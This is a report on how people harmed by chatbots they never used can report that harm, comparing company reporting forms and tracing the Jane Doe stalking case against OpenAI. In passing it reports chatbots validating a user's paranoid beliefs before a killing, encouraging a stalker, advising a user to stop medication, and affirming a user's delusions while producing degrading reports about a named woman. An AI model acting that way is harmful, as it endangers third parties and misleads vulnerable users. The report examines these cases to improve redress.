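# Harm reporting channels for people affected by AI systems who are not users

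## Who is harmed by a chatbot they do not use, and what should a report achieve?

A harm reporting channel is any way for a person to tell a company or a public body that an AI system is causing harm. It may be a web form, an email address, a regulator's complaints desk or a public register of incidents. Many people who need such a channel have never used the chatbot they want to report.

A non-user is anyone harmed or endangered by someone else's use of an AI system who took no part in the conversation, even if they have an account of their own. The developer is the company that makes and runs the chatbot: OpenAI for ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude, Google for Gemini, and xAI for Grok.

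*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most harmed people, organisations or communities that had not interacted with the system. The most common failure, coded 198 times, was malicious use, in which somebody used the tool to defraud, defame, sexualise or otherwise harm somebody else.

The pattern seems to be specific to generative AI. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, which found that the person harmed was usually the one interacting directly with the system. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), which also covers all kinds of AI, found harm to the public in 39% of incidents and harm to users in 35%. None of these figures measures how common the harms are, because incident databases record only incidents that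 became public, and a deepfake of a chief executive becomes public more easily than a campaign of emails against a private person.

### Five kinds of non-user

The most familiar kind of harmed non-user is the target of harassment that a chatbot helped to write. A woman suing as Jane Doe alleges, in Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), that her ex-boyfriend had ChatGPT produce pseudo-clinical reports on her character and sent them to her family and colleagues. OpenAI says it suspended his account when it was first informed, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). A chatbot can also play a part without writing the messages. A man whom US prosecutors indicted for stalking several women said that ChatGPT had encouraged him, according to *ChatGPT Cited in Stalking and Harassment Case Involving Multiple Women*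 (2025), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

People whom users name in violent plans can also be affected. In the spring of 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. He described waiting for her with flowers in the car park of her gym and shooting her if she turned him down. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*.

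A person shown in a generated sexual image may not learn of it for some time. In the incidents that Li and colleagues read, psychological harm from malicious use came largely from pornography of real people made without their knowledge. Sometimes the images appear publicly, as when users of the social network X had Grok digitally undress women in photographs around the start of 2026.

A chatbot can also hurt someone when no user means any harm. Kevin Roose, a technology journalist, published an unsettling conversation with Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Afterwards, several chatbots produced unflattering descriptions of him. *AI Gossip* (2025) treats this as a machine form of gossip with real consequences for reputations. Roose's experience was mild compared with being falsely accused of a crime, but anyone a chatbot makes false statements about is in the same position. There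 is no malicious user to block, and the same statement can appear in any stranger's chat.

Relatives and partners who watch a user become dangerous may notice problems that the user does not. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 accounts of mental harm that a support group, the Human Line Project, had collected through a web form. Ninety came from somebody other than the user, including 40 first-degree relatives and 27 partners. The share of accounts that mentioned loss of insight, the user's failure to see that anything was wrong, was 38 percentage points higher in this group than among users' own accounts. One would expect this if people losing touch with reality are badly placed to report it, though Morrin and colleagues add that relatives may write in about the worse cases.

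Only five of the 185 accounts mentioned harm to others, and the clinicians coding them agreed poorly on that item. The respondents were also self-selected and nobody verified their stories, so the survey cannot show how often families see violence coming. Some relatives are in danger themselves. In Connecticut, a man killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT validated his paranoid beliefs, according to OECD's *AI Chatbot ChatGPT Implicated in Two Tragic Deaths* (2025).

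### Who can see what

A non-user sees the results of a conversation, such as a text message, a picture, or a husband who has stopped sleeping. Only the user and the developer can see the conversation and the account behind it. Doe's lawyers, for instance, had to write their complaint without direct access to the chat logs.

The Florida case shows how much this split matters. The man told ChatGPT in some of the chats that his ex-girlfriend did not know about the threats, according to 爱范儿's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese account that draws on the *Palm Beach Post*. She did know that he kept calling and texting her from temporary numbers generated by apps, and she saved screenshots. Detectives compared the chat logs with the screenshots, found the same pattern of behaviour in both, and concluded that the threat was credible. Her screenshots showed that he was abusive and would not stop, but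 the threat's place, deadline and method were in the chat logs.

OpenAI's automated detection started that case, and the police connected the chats with the harm to the victim. When detection misses something, a report from the person affected has to alert the company instead. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies may be unable to detect some incidents unless the people affected report them. It cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Because those incidents occurred in the running of cloud services, the figure applies only loosely to stalking. The argument applies better, since a monitor that reads chats has no access to a victim's phone.

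### The path of a report, and where it breaks

Here, a report is any message in which someone tells a company or public body that the use of an AI system is causing harm. A notice is a report that an online service must process by law, for example under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act. A complaint is a request for a regulator to investigate or issue an order, or for a company to reconsider a decision. Triage means sorting incoming reports by urgency and deciding who reviews them.

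A non-user who wants to report harm must first find a channel. In a news story archived in the AI Incident Database, the wife of a man who believed he had created a sentient AI told a reporter, "Nobody knows who knows what to do." Some people in her position find each other instead. The Human Line group had around 200 members, including friends and relatives of users, when Michigan Public (2026) described it. A victim may also not know which company to contact, because someone who receives a cruel letter drafted by a chatbot can't tell from the letter which chatbot was used.

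Submitting evidence is difficult for people who have been threatened. OpenAI says people can use its web form to report conversations, shared links, responses, forum posts and GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT. A threatened person usually has none of these, only voicemails or text messages.

The developer must then match the report to an account, and a name or phone number may not identify one. The temporary numbers in the Florida case would have been little help in finding the man's ChatGPT account. Some sexual images are made without an account with the model's developer. In every incident where Li and colleagues could identify the "nudification" tool, it ran on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download and run without the original developer's knowledge.

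The next step is triage, and a death threat can arrive in the same queue as a complaint about a rude poem. OpenAI uses automated systems and a trained team to review reports, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. Sidhu and colleagues note that the industry has no standard way to classify incidents and that large volumes of automated alerts already burden the people who check them.

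A reviewer has to decide whether a user's words describe a plan, a fiction or a moment of distress. The Florida man boasted to ChatGPT that he had a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said he owned no guns. The officer who read his logs saw only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies, and still judged that they showed rehearsal and planning, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which relays *USA Today*. A reviewer who reads too little into such messages misses the danger, while one who believes every report lets malicious people get others banned.

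A company can respond to a report with the wrong action. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, the company revokes access when it detects people trying to use its tools to plan or carry out violence. Closing an account may slow a stalker, but it doesn't remove pictures already in circulation or stop the model from repeating a falsehood to the next user who asks.

The reporter then needs a reply, at least to decide whether to take precautions such as changing the locks. When the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent OpenAI 20 reports of harmful ChatGPT output, it got one response, which offered no next steps, according to the group's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Those reports came from researchers testing the chatbot as users, so they are only indirect evidence of how OpenAI would handle a stalking victim's report.

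A non-user whose report gets no reply has no decision to appeal, unlike a user whose account the company closes. Even users struggle when they complain. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), an interview study of people with AI companions, describes one participant for whom support channels and forums had worked as "instruments of dismissal".

The last stage is the public record, and most reports probably never reach it. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 AI incidents with the US securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. Securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, so the low figure is not very surprising, but it means outsiders must learn of most incidents some other way, usually from the news. The OECD's *OpenAI Sued for ChatGPT's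 Role in Stalking and Harassment* (2026) is dated one day after Doe filed suit and about five months after she says she wrote to OpenAI.

### Three purposes

A harm report might achieve three things, which people who discuss such reports often fail to distinguish. It might stop a present danger. It might get the injured person a remedy, such as a correction, the removal of an image, evidence for a court, or money. Or it might help others avoid the same harm by showing a developer or the public what went wrong.

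The three need different recipients and different speeds. A mother complained to the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, that during her son's "delusional breakdown" ChatGPT had told him to stop taking his medication. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* counts hers among seven such complaints. A complaint like that may help the agency decide what to investigate, but it is not a way to reach a son in crisis the same night.

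These purposes can also conflict. Closing an account immediately may be safest for the victim, but if the company then deletes the conversations, she loses the evidence for her lawsuit. Publishing the details of her case teaches other people the warning signs but may expose her again. Research on incident reporting has mostly focused on learning, and even for that purpose Sidhu and colleagues find no consensus on whether a report should support a full analysis of causes or only flag a case for investigation. They also find little work on how to help members of the public report incidents.

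Li and colleagues doubt that developers will fix this unprompted, because a chatbot mostly benefits its users, while non-users it harms must rely on routes to recourse that are "indirect and inefficient", such as suing. A company that fears bad publicity may do better than these incentives alone would lead it to. Still, the incentives explain why the existence of a channel on paper is little evidence that it works.

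### Six tests and five kinds of channel

Six questions follow from the stages and the purposes.

1. Is the channel open to non-users? A form that demands a login or a link to the chat shuts out the people who have neither.
2. Does it accept their evidence? Screenshots, voicemails and a relative's observations are often all that they have.
3. Does it reach someone who can act? Sympathy from a support desk protects nobody if the desk cannot open the account or pass the case on.
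4. Is it fast enough? A threat with a deadline at the end of the month needs an answer within hours or days, while a correction can sometimes wait.
5. Does it explain and allow challenge? A person who hears nothing cannot plan for her safety or point out a mistake, and an accused user may have been wronged too.
6. Does it leave a record others can learn from? Without one, each victim starts from nothing and each developer can treat the case as the first.

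Five kinds of channel could take these reports. Company reporting forms go straight to the developer, which can see the conversation and close the account. Online platforms such as social networks run notice systems for illegal content, and the Digital Services Act requires them to prioritise notices from trusted flaggers, organisations with a recognised standing to send them. Regulators take complaints and can sometimes order a company to act. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a practice from computer security, the finder of a flaw reports it privately, gives the maker time to fix it, and then publishes it. Incident databases collect public records of harm, mostly from news reports, and can define incidents broadly. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), the monitor's entry on the Florida case, counts it as an incident even though the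 killing never happened.

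## What can a non-user send to a chatbot company?

Suppose a woman's ex-partner emails her a PDF report on her personality, written in the style of a psychologist's assessment, and boasts in the email that he made it with ChatGPT. She has the file, his name and his email address, but no link to the chat. This imaginary case resembles what Jane Doe alleges in her lawsuit against OpenAI.

Her obvious first step is to tell OpenAI, since only the developer can open the conversation or close the account. OpenAI has a form she can use. But most reporting routes at the big chatbot companies start from content on the company's service, such as a message, a shared chat or a posted image, and she has none of these.

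Companies also change these routes often, so a description is reliable only for the date it was written. In June 2025, Anthropic's *Reporting Harmful or Illegal Content* offered people a thumbs-down button and a contact for safety issues. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* had added web forms and addressed any "user or member of the public".

### Taking the PDF through OpenAI's routes

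The quickest route starts inside a conversation. As OpenAI described it in July 2026, a person taps the thumbs-down under a ChatGPT message, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern", and follows the prompts. The messages that produced the PDF are in the ex-partner's chat, so only he can report them this way. The woman could upload the PDF to ChatGPT herself and give the response a thumbs-down, but she would be reporting her own conversation.

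ChatGPT users can also publish a conversation at its own web address, which OpenAI calls a shared link. Anyone who opens one on the web can scroll to the top and click "Report conversation", and the phone apps have a similar option. The report directs OpenAI to the chat itself, so the recipient doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT wrote anything. But someone who wants to upset another person with a document will usually send the document rather than a link to the chat.

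Custom GPTs, which users can set up and share with other people, have their own report buttons. If the ex-partner had built one that answered questions about her and shared it around her office, she could open it, click its name and choose "Report GPT". She could also report a single conversation with it, but she would have to start one first, which would make her a user. These buttons don't help with the PDF, because she can't tell from the file whether he used a custom GPT or an ordinary chat, and if he did build a GPT, she doesn't know where to find it.

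A non-user can report content to OpenAI through a web form, which the company announced along with the launch of Sora, its video generator. Chan Park, OpenAI's head of US and Canada policy, called the form "publicly accessible" in a letter to US senators. It takes reports of policy violations and illegal content, including pages on ChatGPT Sites, which have no report button. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Report Content* asked for URLs "where available", so a non-user without a link could still file a report. The form also has a box for additional information.

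She should first enter her ex-partner's name and email address in that box. If he used the same address to open his ChatGPT account, OpenAI may be able to find the account. She could then add the date the PDF arrived, his boast word for word, and a few distinctive sentences from the report. A reviewer with access to his account could look for those sentences in his chats. OpenAI doesn't promise to search for an account using these details, but without them it would have almost nothing to search with.

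If she believes the PDF is illegal, OpenAI asks her to explain why in detail and, if possible, to name the specific law. It warns that it may be unable to act without enough information. This is hard for someone who received the file that morning, because whether a fake psychological assessment amounts to harassment or defamation depends on where she lives, who else received it and what else he has done. A lawyer might need time to answer. She would probably do better to report a policy violation and describe the facts.

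She must also attest that her report is truthful, accurate, complete and made in good faith. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) adds that the company may act against people who misuse the complaints process, for instance by submitting "manifestly unfounded" notices. An honest report with gaps is not misuse, but the warning may still deter her, because she cannot see the chat and has only his word that ChatGPT was involved. It would be sensible for her to mark clearly what she knows and what she is inferring.

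### What she hears back, and what he hears

After she submits the form, she should get a message confirming that OpenAI has received it. She can show this dated receipt to the police or a court as proof that the company had her report. The report stays confidential between her and OpenAI, so other victims can't learn from it unless she or OpenAI publishes something about it.

If OpenAI takes action, it will notify the "content owner", presumably her ex-partner. Confidentiality should keep her name out of that notice, but he may guess who reported him if he sent the PDF to only one person and lost his account a week later. OpenAI does not promise to tell her before it tells him, and that warning would matter a great deal to her if she is afraid of him.

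OpenAI decides whether to tell her the outcome. In its general moderation policy, updated in May 2026, it commits to telling reporters, "as appropriate", whether it took enforcement action. OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act* (2026), updated in July, is less generous, limiting follow-up to cases where the company needs more information or has more to share. Neither policy gives her a way to contest a decision to do nothing. OpenAI has an appeals address, trustandsafety@openai.com, but it offers appeals to people whose own content or activity it has acted against.

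The British policy also sets a target of ten business days for reviewing reports, with more time for complex ones. OpenAI's *The Australian Online Safety Act* has the same target. For all other reports, OpenAI aims only to be as quick as possible. A two-week wait might be tolerable for the PDF, since the damage is already done, but neither policy describes a faster process for someone in danger.

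Some of OpenAI's wording seems to exclude non-users. As of October 2026, OpenAI's page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* introduced the form for illegal content with the words "if you are a user", although the article of the Act it cites covers any individual or entity. The page also directs people in the EU to an AI chat interface and a North American toll-free number, and OpenAI replies in English whatever language they write in.

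OpenAI's online safety complaint forms have the same problem. OpenAI addresses the British form to "a UK user", and in June 2026 it addressed the Australian form to "a user that resides in Australia". Yet the company's explanations of both laws are written for anyone in the country and mention reports from "third parties, including our users". Loose drafting seems more likely than a policy of turning non-users away, but someone who has never had an account may reasonably conclude from the word "user" that the form is for somebody else. Both forms are for complaints that OpenAI itself is breaking the law, so the woman with the PDF should start with the general form.

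A support organisation could write on a non-user's behalf. In Britain, trusted flaggers send their reports through the same forms from an organisational email address, and OpenAI reviews the material "just like all other reports". An experienced caseworker may write a better report than a frightened person would, but OpenAI does not promise to read it sooner.

### If he had used another chatbot

She would probably get stuck at the second step with Mistral AI, the French developer of Le Chat. As of May 2026, Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content?* listed the full URL of the content as a required field. In June 2026, its *Report Content* required people to share a private chat before reporting it. Only the person who has the chat can share it, so she would have to ask her ex-partner to share the chat she wants to use as evidence against him.

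This is a pity, because the rest of Mistral's form is good. It has categories such as harmful speech, violence and non-consensual sexual imagery, and fields for who is involved and when the content appeared. Reporters also give their country so that Mistral can apply the right law. She would have to give her name and email address, which are optional only in reports of child sexual abuse material, but Mistral promises not to pass them to third parties.

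Google requires people to sign in to rate a Gemini answer or report a general problem, according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* as of April 2026. A legal report starts from a menu under the answer, which she does not have. If she has a Google account, she could choose "Report a problem", describe the PDF and attach a screenshot. Google says trained teams review this feedback. It attaches the associated conversation to help them, but the relevant conversation belongs to someone else.

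Anthropic is more open to reports from non-users. It invites members of the public to report content that another user has shared publicly or that they "receive in a Claude output". An emailed PDF doesn't clearly fit either description, so she should use Anthropic's form for any content that breaks its usage policies or local law. She should avoid the safety email address, because Anthropic asks for enough detail there to replicate the issue, which she can't supply if she only received the PDF.

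Anthropic's regional pages are again written for users. *Designated point of contact for users in the EU* offers a chat tool, and *Report a concern Australian DIS Standard compliance* lists the thumbs-down button before other options and complaints.

Microsoft comes closest to accepting the report she wants to make, which is about a man's behaviour. Its "Report a Concern" form takes reports of "content or conduct" that may break its policies or the law and sends each one to the appropriate team, according to Microsoft's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA) Contact Information* as of June 2026. The feedback tool in its chatbot, Copilot, is less useful to her because Microsoft (2026) describes it as being for people who come across harmful content while using Copilot. A separate abuse portal had a "Responsible AI" category in February 2025, but Microsoft's *Abuse Report* listed it among reports about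 a URL.

In July 2026, ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, checked the main safety page of Character.AI, which lets users chat with invented characters. According to its *Reporting Mechanism Reference*, ConductAtlas found a link to support but no explanation of what people could report or how long a review would take. ConductAtlas has low confidence in this assessment because the details may be behind the link. The Australian online safety regulator, eSafety, also lists a help and support page, which it describes as being for Character.AI users.

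### Intimate images are the exception

If the attachment had been a faked nude photograph, she would have had much better options. xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026) describes a procedure that doesn't require a Grok or xAI account. The person shown or an authorized representative can report real or generated images. The company promises to remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request and to tell the reporter the outcome. The procedure seems fairly new, since in January 2026 the only reporting options eSafety listed for Grok were a flag icon, the reporting tools of the social network X, and a support email.

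The deadline comes from the US Take It Down Act, which, according to the FTC, gives covered platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes. On its *US Take It Down Act* page, X makes the same promises for images posted on its platform, where many of Grok's pictures end up. X also lets people in the US report without an account.

Microsoft has also redesigned its form for reporting these images to cover AI-generated pictures and accept reports from a victim's representative, according to its *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery* (2026). StopNCII.org lets a victim create a digital fingerprint of an image without the picture leaving her device, and Microsoft uses these fingerprints to check for matching images on Bing, OneDrive, Xbox and the free version of Teams. A victim who has the picture can therefore act without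 knowing where it is circulating, which most reporting forms don't allow.

Meta is stricter about who may report. As of July 2026, it offered a report link beside the content and a privacy form for photos and videos that other people post on Meta AI and on Vibes, Meta's app for AI-generated video. A parent can ask for the removal of an image of a child under 13, but a 15-year-old must file the request herself unless she is mentally or physically unable to. This rule is presumably meant to protect the teenager's privacy, but it also means that a girl who is too ashamed to report a picture cannot have her mother do it. Residents of Texas get a more detailed form for deepfake nudes under a state law named in Meta's *How to report deepfake intimate imagery*.

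A company may also have a reporting form that is hard for non-users to use. The news site Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms in the week before the US deadline in May 2026 and found some way to report deepfake nudes on all but one. On five of the 16, it found no link that worked for logged-out people, according to its article *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*. Two of the five said they would offer one from the day of the deadline.

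Someone whom a Grok user is stalking gets far less help from the company than someone whom a user has undressed in an image. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which took effect in August under xAI's new name, forbids stalking, defamation and doxing (publishing someone's private details). People can report a breach by pressing "Report Issue" in Grok or writing to support@x.ai, a general support address. The company sets no deadline for these reports and does not promise an answer, whereas it replies to reports of undressed images within two days. A death threat is surely more urgent than an image, but no law like the Take It Down Act covers it.

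### The companies' promises compared

Of the routes in the table below, only OpenAI's web form comes with a promise of a receipt, and only xAI's procedure for intimate images comes with a firm promise to disclose the outcome. "Not stated" means the company makes no commitment either way when describing that route. The table does not show whether the companies keep their promises.

| Route and date | Account needed? | Link needed? | Harms covered | Can one report a person or account? | Receipt promised? | Outcome disclosed? |
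|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, web form, June 2026 | No | "Where available" | Policy violations, illegal content | Only as additional information | Yes | "As appropriate" (policy of May 2026) |
| OpenAI, report buttons, July 2026 | Not stated | Needs the chat, shared link or GPT | Safety or legal concerns | A GPT, but not a person | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, web form, August 2026 | No, open to the public | Not stated | Breaches of usage policies or local law | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
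| Google, Gemini feedback, April 2026 | Yes | No, but legal reports start under the answer | Unsafe or inaccurate answers, legal issues, general problems | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta, Meta AI and Vibes, July 2026 | Not stated | Report link is beside the content | Privacy violations in posted photos and videos | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI, intimate images, May 2026 | No | In the app, yes; on the web form, not stated | Intimate images, real or generated | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
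| SpaceXSI, support email, August 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Breaches of the usage policy | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Character.AI, Safety Center, July 2026, as recorded by ConductAtlas | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft, Report a Concern, June 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Content or conduct that breaks policy or law | Yes, conduct | Not stated | Not stated |
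| Mistral AI, web form, May 2026 | Not stated, but name and email required | Yes | Listed categories, including violence and sexual imagery | Only in the description | Not stated | Possibly |

Someone who reports through a route without a receipt should keep her own copy of what she sent and when.

### When the chatbot itself is the source of the falsehood

Privacy requests, by contrast, deal with what a chatbot tells strangers about a person. There may be no malicious user to report, as when several chatbots began to describe the journalist Kevin Roose unkindly. The person asks the developer to delete or correct the information, usually relying on data protection rights. Anthropic takes these requests at privacy@anthropic.com and reports of erroneous, biased or offensive answers at usersafety@anthropic.com. If Claude makes false statements about someone, she has good reason to write to both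 addresses, since the first request relies on a right and the second is feedback for improving the model.

How a company can correct a falsehood depends on where it came from. If a chatbot that searches the web took it from a particular page, the remedy is to change the page or stop the chatbot from using it. When people report a website, OpenAI's Model Quality team may apply filters so that ChatGPT does not rely on an unreliable source. Meta has a form for reporting a source or link that Meta AI used in an answer.

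Anthropic will consider blocking a URL that appears in Claude's answers, but it asks for proof that the person making the request owns the address, such as a receipt for the domain registration. A woman whose ex-partner is defaming her on his own blog couldn't provide that proof, so she would have to use Anthropic's general form and argue that the content breaks a policy or a law.

Other falsehoods come from the model. Training a language model means adjusting a vast set of numbers until it predicts text well, so there is no entry under her name that an employee could correct. The model may also produce a plausible sentence about her that no source contains. A developer can filter answers that mention her, or train the next version differently. But a filter may miss a reworded question, or block true statements about her and about other people with the same name. The remedy is therefore often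 closer to suppression than to correction. Because answers vary, she should repeat the question a few times before sending the company the exact question, the answer and the date.

A privacy request would achieve little for the PDF, because it is on her ex-partner's computer and in her inbox, where OpenAI cannot delete it. The chat used to write it contains information about her, so she could ask OpenAI to delete that information, but OpenAI would have to find the chat and weigh his interest in it against hers. She may not want the chat deleted, since it could be the best evidence of who wrote the report. She would do better to use the web form to ask OpenAI to preserve it, though the company does not promise to do so.

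## What happened when a stalking victim reported a ChatGPT user?

In November 2025 the woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe emailed the company to say that a ChatGPT user was stalking her. Five months later she filed that email and OpenAI's reply in San Francisco Superior Court, making this a rare case in which outsiders can read both.

Her story comes mainly from two documents dated 9 April 2026. Doe's *Complaint* (2026) is her lawyers' account of the case. The *Declaration of Jane Doe* (2026) is a shorter statement that she made under penalty of perjury, with the emails attached. The declaration is the better evidence. Her lawyers did not have the chat logs, so they inferred what ChatGPT had told the user from the documents he sent her, his own descriptions and the changes in his behaviour. Claims supported only by the complaint are allegations.

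### A ban that lasted a day

The user, a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur, came to believe in 2025 that he had used ChatGPT to invent a cure for sleep apnea. On 28 July Doe wrote to him, urging him to get an outside perspective. She knew he trusted the chatbot, so she included a prompt for him to paste into it with one of his own emails. The prompt asked for an objective analysis of the writer's mental state. He replied on 2 August that ChatGPT now scored him as "a level 10 in sanity". He had also sent her psychological evaluations of them both, and she says he later sent such reports about her to her friends and colleagues.

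Around 28 August, OpenAI told him it was deactivating his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed. Doe alleges that OpenAI refused the appeal the same day and said it would consider no others, then restored his access the next day and apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" the account. She knows this because he copied her on the emails. The dates may be slightly wrong, since an appeal acknowledgement among her exhibits is dated 29 August, and about two days later he was still complaining that he couldn't access his account.

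Doe alleges that a member of OpenAI's safety team decided to restore his account. According to her complaint, the account this person reviewed contained the names of people he was targeting and conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". The evidence about the titles is thin. They come from a screenshot he sent her around 25 September, nearly four weeks after OpenAI restored the account, so those chats may not have existed when anyone reviewed it.

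The second title may also be less sinister than it sounds. *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, guesses that the second title refers to his theory that a mother's sleep apnea suffocates her fetus. One of the files he emailed to OpenAI was called "Fetal Asphyxiation from Maternal Sleep Apnea", which fits this guess.

The weapons flag could have been a mistake of the same kind. The many documents about asphyxiation in his account might well have triggered an automated detector, although nobody outside OpenAI knows what set it off. His January arrest over bomb threats can't show what was in his chats in August, though Doe's lawyers argue that it proves the ban was right. Still, a reviewer who cleared him of planning a massacre might have noticed the reports about a named woman. OpenAI's usage policies prohibited harassment,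 defamation and evaluating people by their personal traits.

Soon afterwards he sent OpenAI one of the reports himself. While complaining that his paid Pro subscription was still missing, he emailed the company's trust and safety address a link to what he called "AI scientific research". Doe alleges that the link led to a ChatGPT report that gave her full name and scored her on twelve aspects of her behaviour.

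On 31 August somebody signing as OpenAI Support replied from the trust and safety address, telling him to check that he was logged into the right account and to send a screen recording if the problem persisted. He wrote back asking for a phone call, called it a matter "of life or death", and said he was writing about 215 scientific papers. OpenAI now had a link to the kind of material that a non-user usually can't supply, though the person answering may have seen only a subscription problem and an agitated customer.

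### The notice of 13 November

On 13 November the man sent OpenAI an email titled "CRIMINAL_DISCOVERY", about the medical literature on breathing, and blind-copied Doe. At 10:39 that morning she forwarded it, with her own message, to the three addresses he had used: trustandsafety@openai.com, support@openai.com and support-team@mail.openai.com. She copied in contacts at the FBI and the San Francisco police.

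So she found her reporting channel through her stalker. The first of those addresses is OpenAI's appeals address. Nothing in her filings suggests she used a web form.

In the message, Doe gave the user's name and email address and called him "my ex-boyfriend and stalker". She wrote that he had used ChatGPT to humiliate her for seven months, and she described a "psychological analysis and scoring system" that scored her 31.2 out of 120. He had sent it to her family, friends, business associates and managers. She said ChatGPT let him produce far more material than he could have written alone, and that its authoritative-looking documents confirmed his delusions and made him "more extreme and unpredictable".

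She asked OpenAI to ban him and all associated accounts permanently, and to preserve seven months of his data. She also offered to talk immediately and to provide more documents.

Her report is a good one, with enough information to find the account. OpenAI may already have had the document she was describing. A score of 31.2 out of 120 is exactly 26%, and according to her complaint, 26% was her final score in the document he had linked to in August. If the two documents were the same, anyone who searched the trust and safety inbox for his address could have found it.

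Her message did not mention a threat of violence, however, and the explicit threats described in her filings all came after she sent it. She also didn't mention the August ban, which she knew about, or the screenshot, whose conversation titles she hadn't yet noticed. Someone sorting reports by urgency would have had some excuse for not handling hers first, and perhaps for taking days, but hardly for taking months.

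### One reply, then the threats

OpenAI replied from its support address the next afternoon, about 29 hours after she wrote. The writer called her report "extremely serious and troubling", said the company was carefully reviewing the information, and invited her to send more. The writer added that, for privacy reasons, OpenAI could not discuss action against a particular user. The reply did not mention preserving the reported user's data.

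Doe's lawyers treat this as a promise of "appropriate action" that OpenAI broke, but OpenAI promised action only "where violations of our policies are identified". If a reviewer had found no violation on the account, OpenAI would have owed her nothing further under that sentence, and she would never have learned the outcome.

She says she heard nothing more from OpenAI. On 15 November the man left her a voicemail accusing her of harming young people. On 30 December he left another, saying he was checking whether she was alive and had no idea if someone had "put [her] 6 feet under". The next day he warned her that she did not have much time to get out of this with her legs intact.

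Later that day he sent her and her family a message in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as plain text, and told them to paste it into any AI to read it. The decoded message said that she had disappeared and that he had no evidence she was alive. On 6 January 2026 he texted her, "Who is going to kill you?" Doe says she had panic attacks, changed every part of her daily routine and contemplated suicide to protect her family.

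Her lawyers allege in the complaint that he used ChatGPT to encode the Base64 message. Doe swears in her declaration only that he sent it, and many free tools can do the encoding. He could have left the voicemails and sent the text message without a chatbot. A ban in November might have stopped new reports or cut him off from something that was feeding his delusions, but he would still have had his phone and could have moved to another chatbot.

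OpenAI could have helped in ways other than a ban, by preserving the chats or telling the police officer what was in them. It had the officer's address and copied him on its reply. It is unclear whether the police ever asked for the chats. Doe does not describe sending OpenAI the later threats, so the company may not have known about them. Her lawyers allege "on information and belief" that OpenAI did not assist the prosecution, which means they believe this but can't yet prove it.

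Police arrested the man less than two weeks after the text message, and he faced four felony counts, including communicating a bomb threat and assault with a deadly weapon. According to Doe's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), there was a separate warrant for electronic harassment and stalking. The criminal court found him incompetent to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility. The state took too long to move him there from jail, and on 8 April the court ordered his release.

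### The suspension and the court order

That day Doe's lawyers asked OpenAI's lawyers to have the company terminate the account, tell her if he tried to return, notify the police and any other victims, and hand over his chats. OpenAI agreed to suspend the account but rejected the other requests, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions*. Her lawyers also say OpenAI offered to take some steps to stop him opening new accounts, "pending a full review".

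OpenAI dates the suspension to 8 April, 146 days after her notice. The delay left him free to use ChatGPT against her for ten weeks at most, because he was in custody from January, presumably without a chatbot. But all the threats from 15 November onwards fell within those ten weeks.

Doe sued on 9 April. The next day, OpenAI said it was reviewing her filing and had, "with current information", identified and suspended the relevant accounts, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI also said it had kept improving ChatGPT's training to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. The statement responds to the part of her lawsuit about how the chatbot treated the user, but does not explain what OpenAI did with her email.

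On 10 April her lawyers asked for a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order that lasts until a fuller hearing. They repeated their earlier requests and asked for OpenAI's internal records on the weapons flag, the restoration of the man's account and her notice. They argued that a suspension would not harm OpenAI. They said a promise was not enough because OpenAI had already banned the man once and let him back.

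On 13 April, the next working day, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give the chat logs to Doe's legal team by 17 April, Bloomberg Government reported. The reported terms do not include the warnings Doe wanted OpenAI to send to her, other possible victims and the police.

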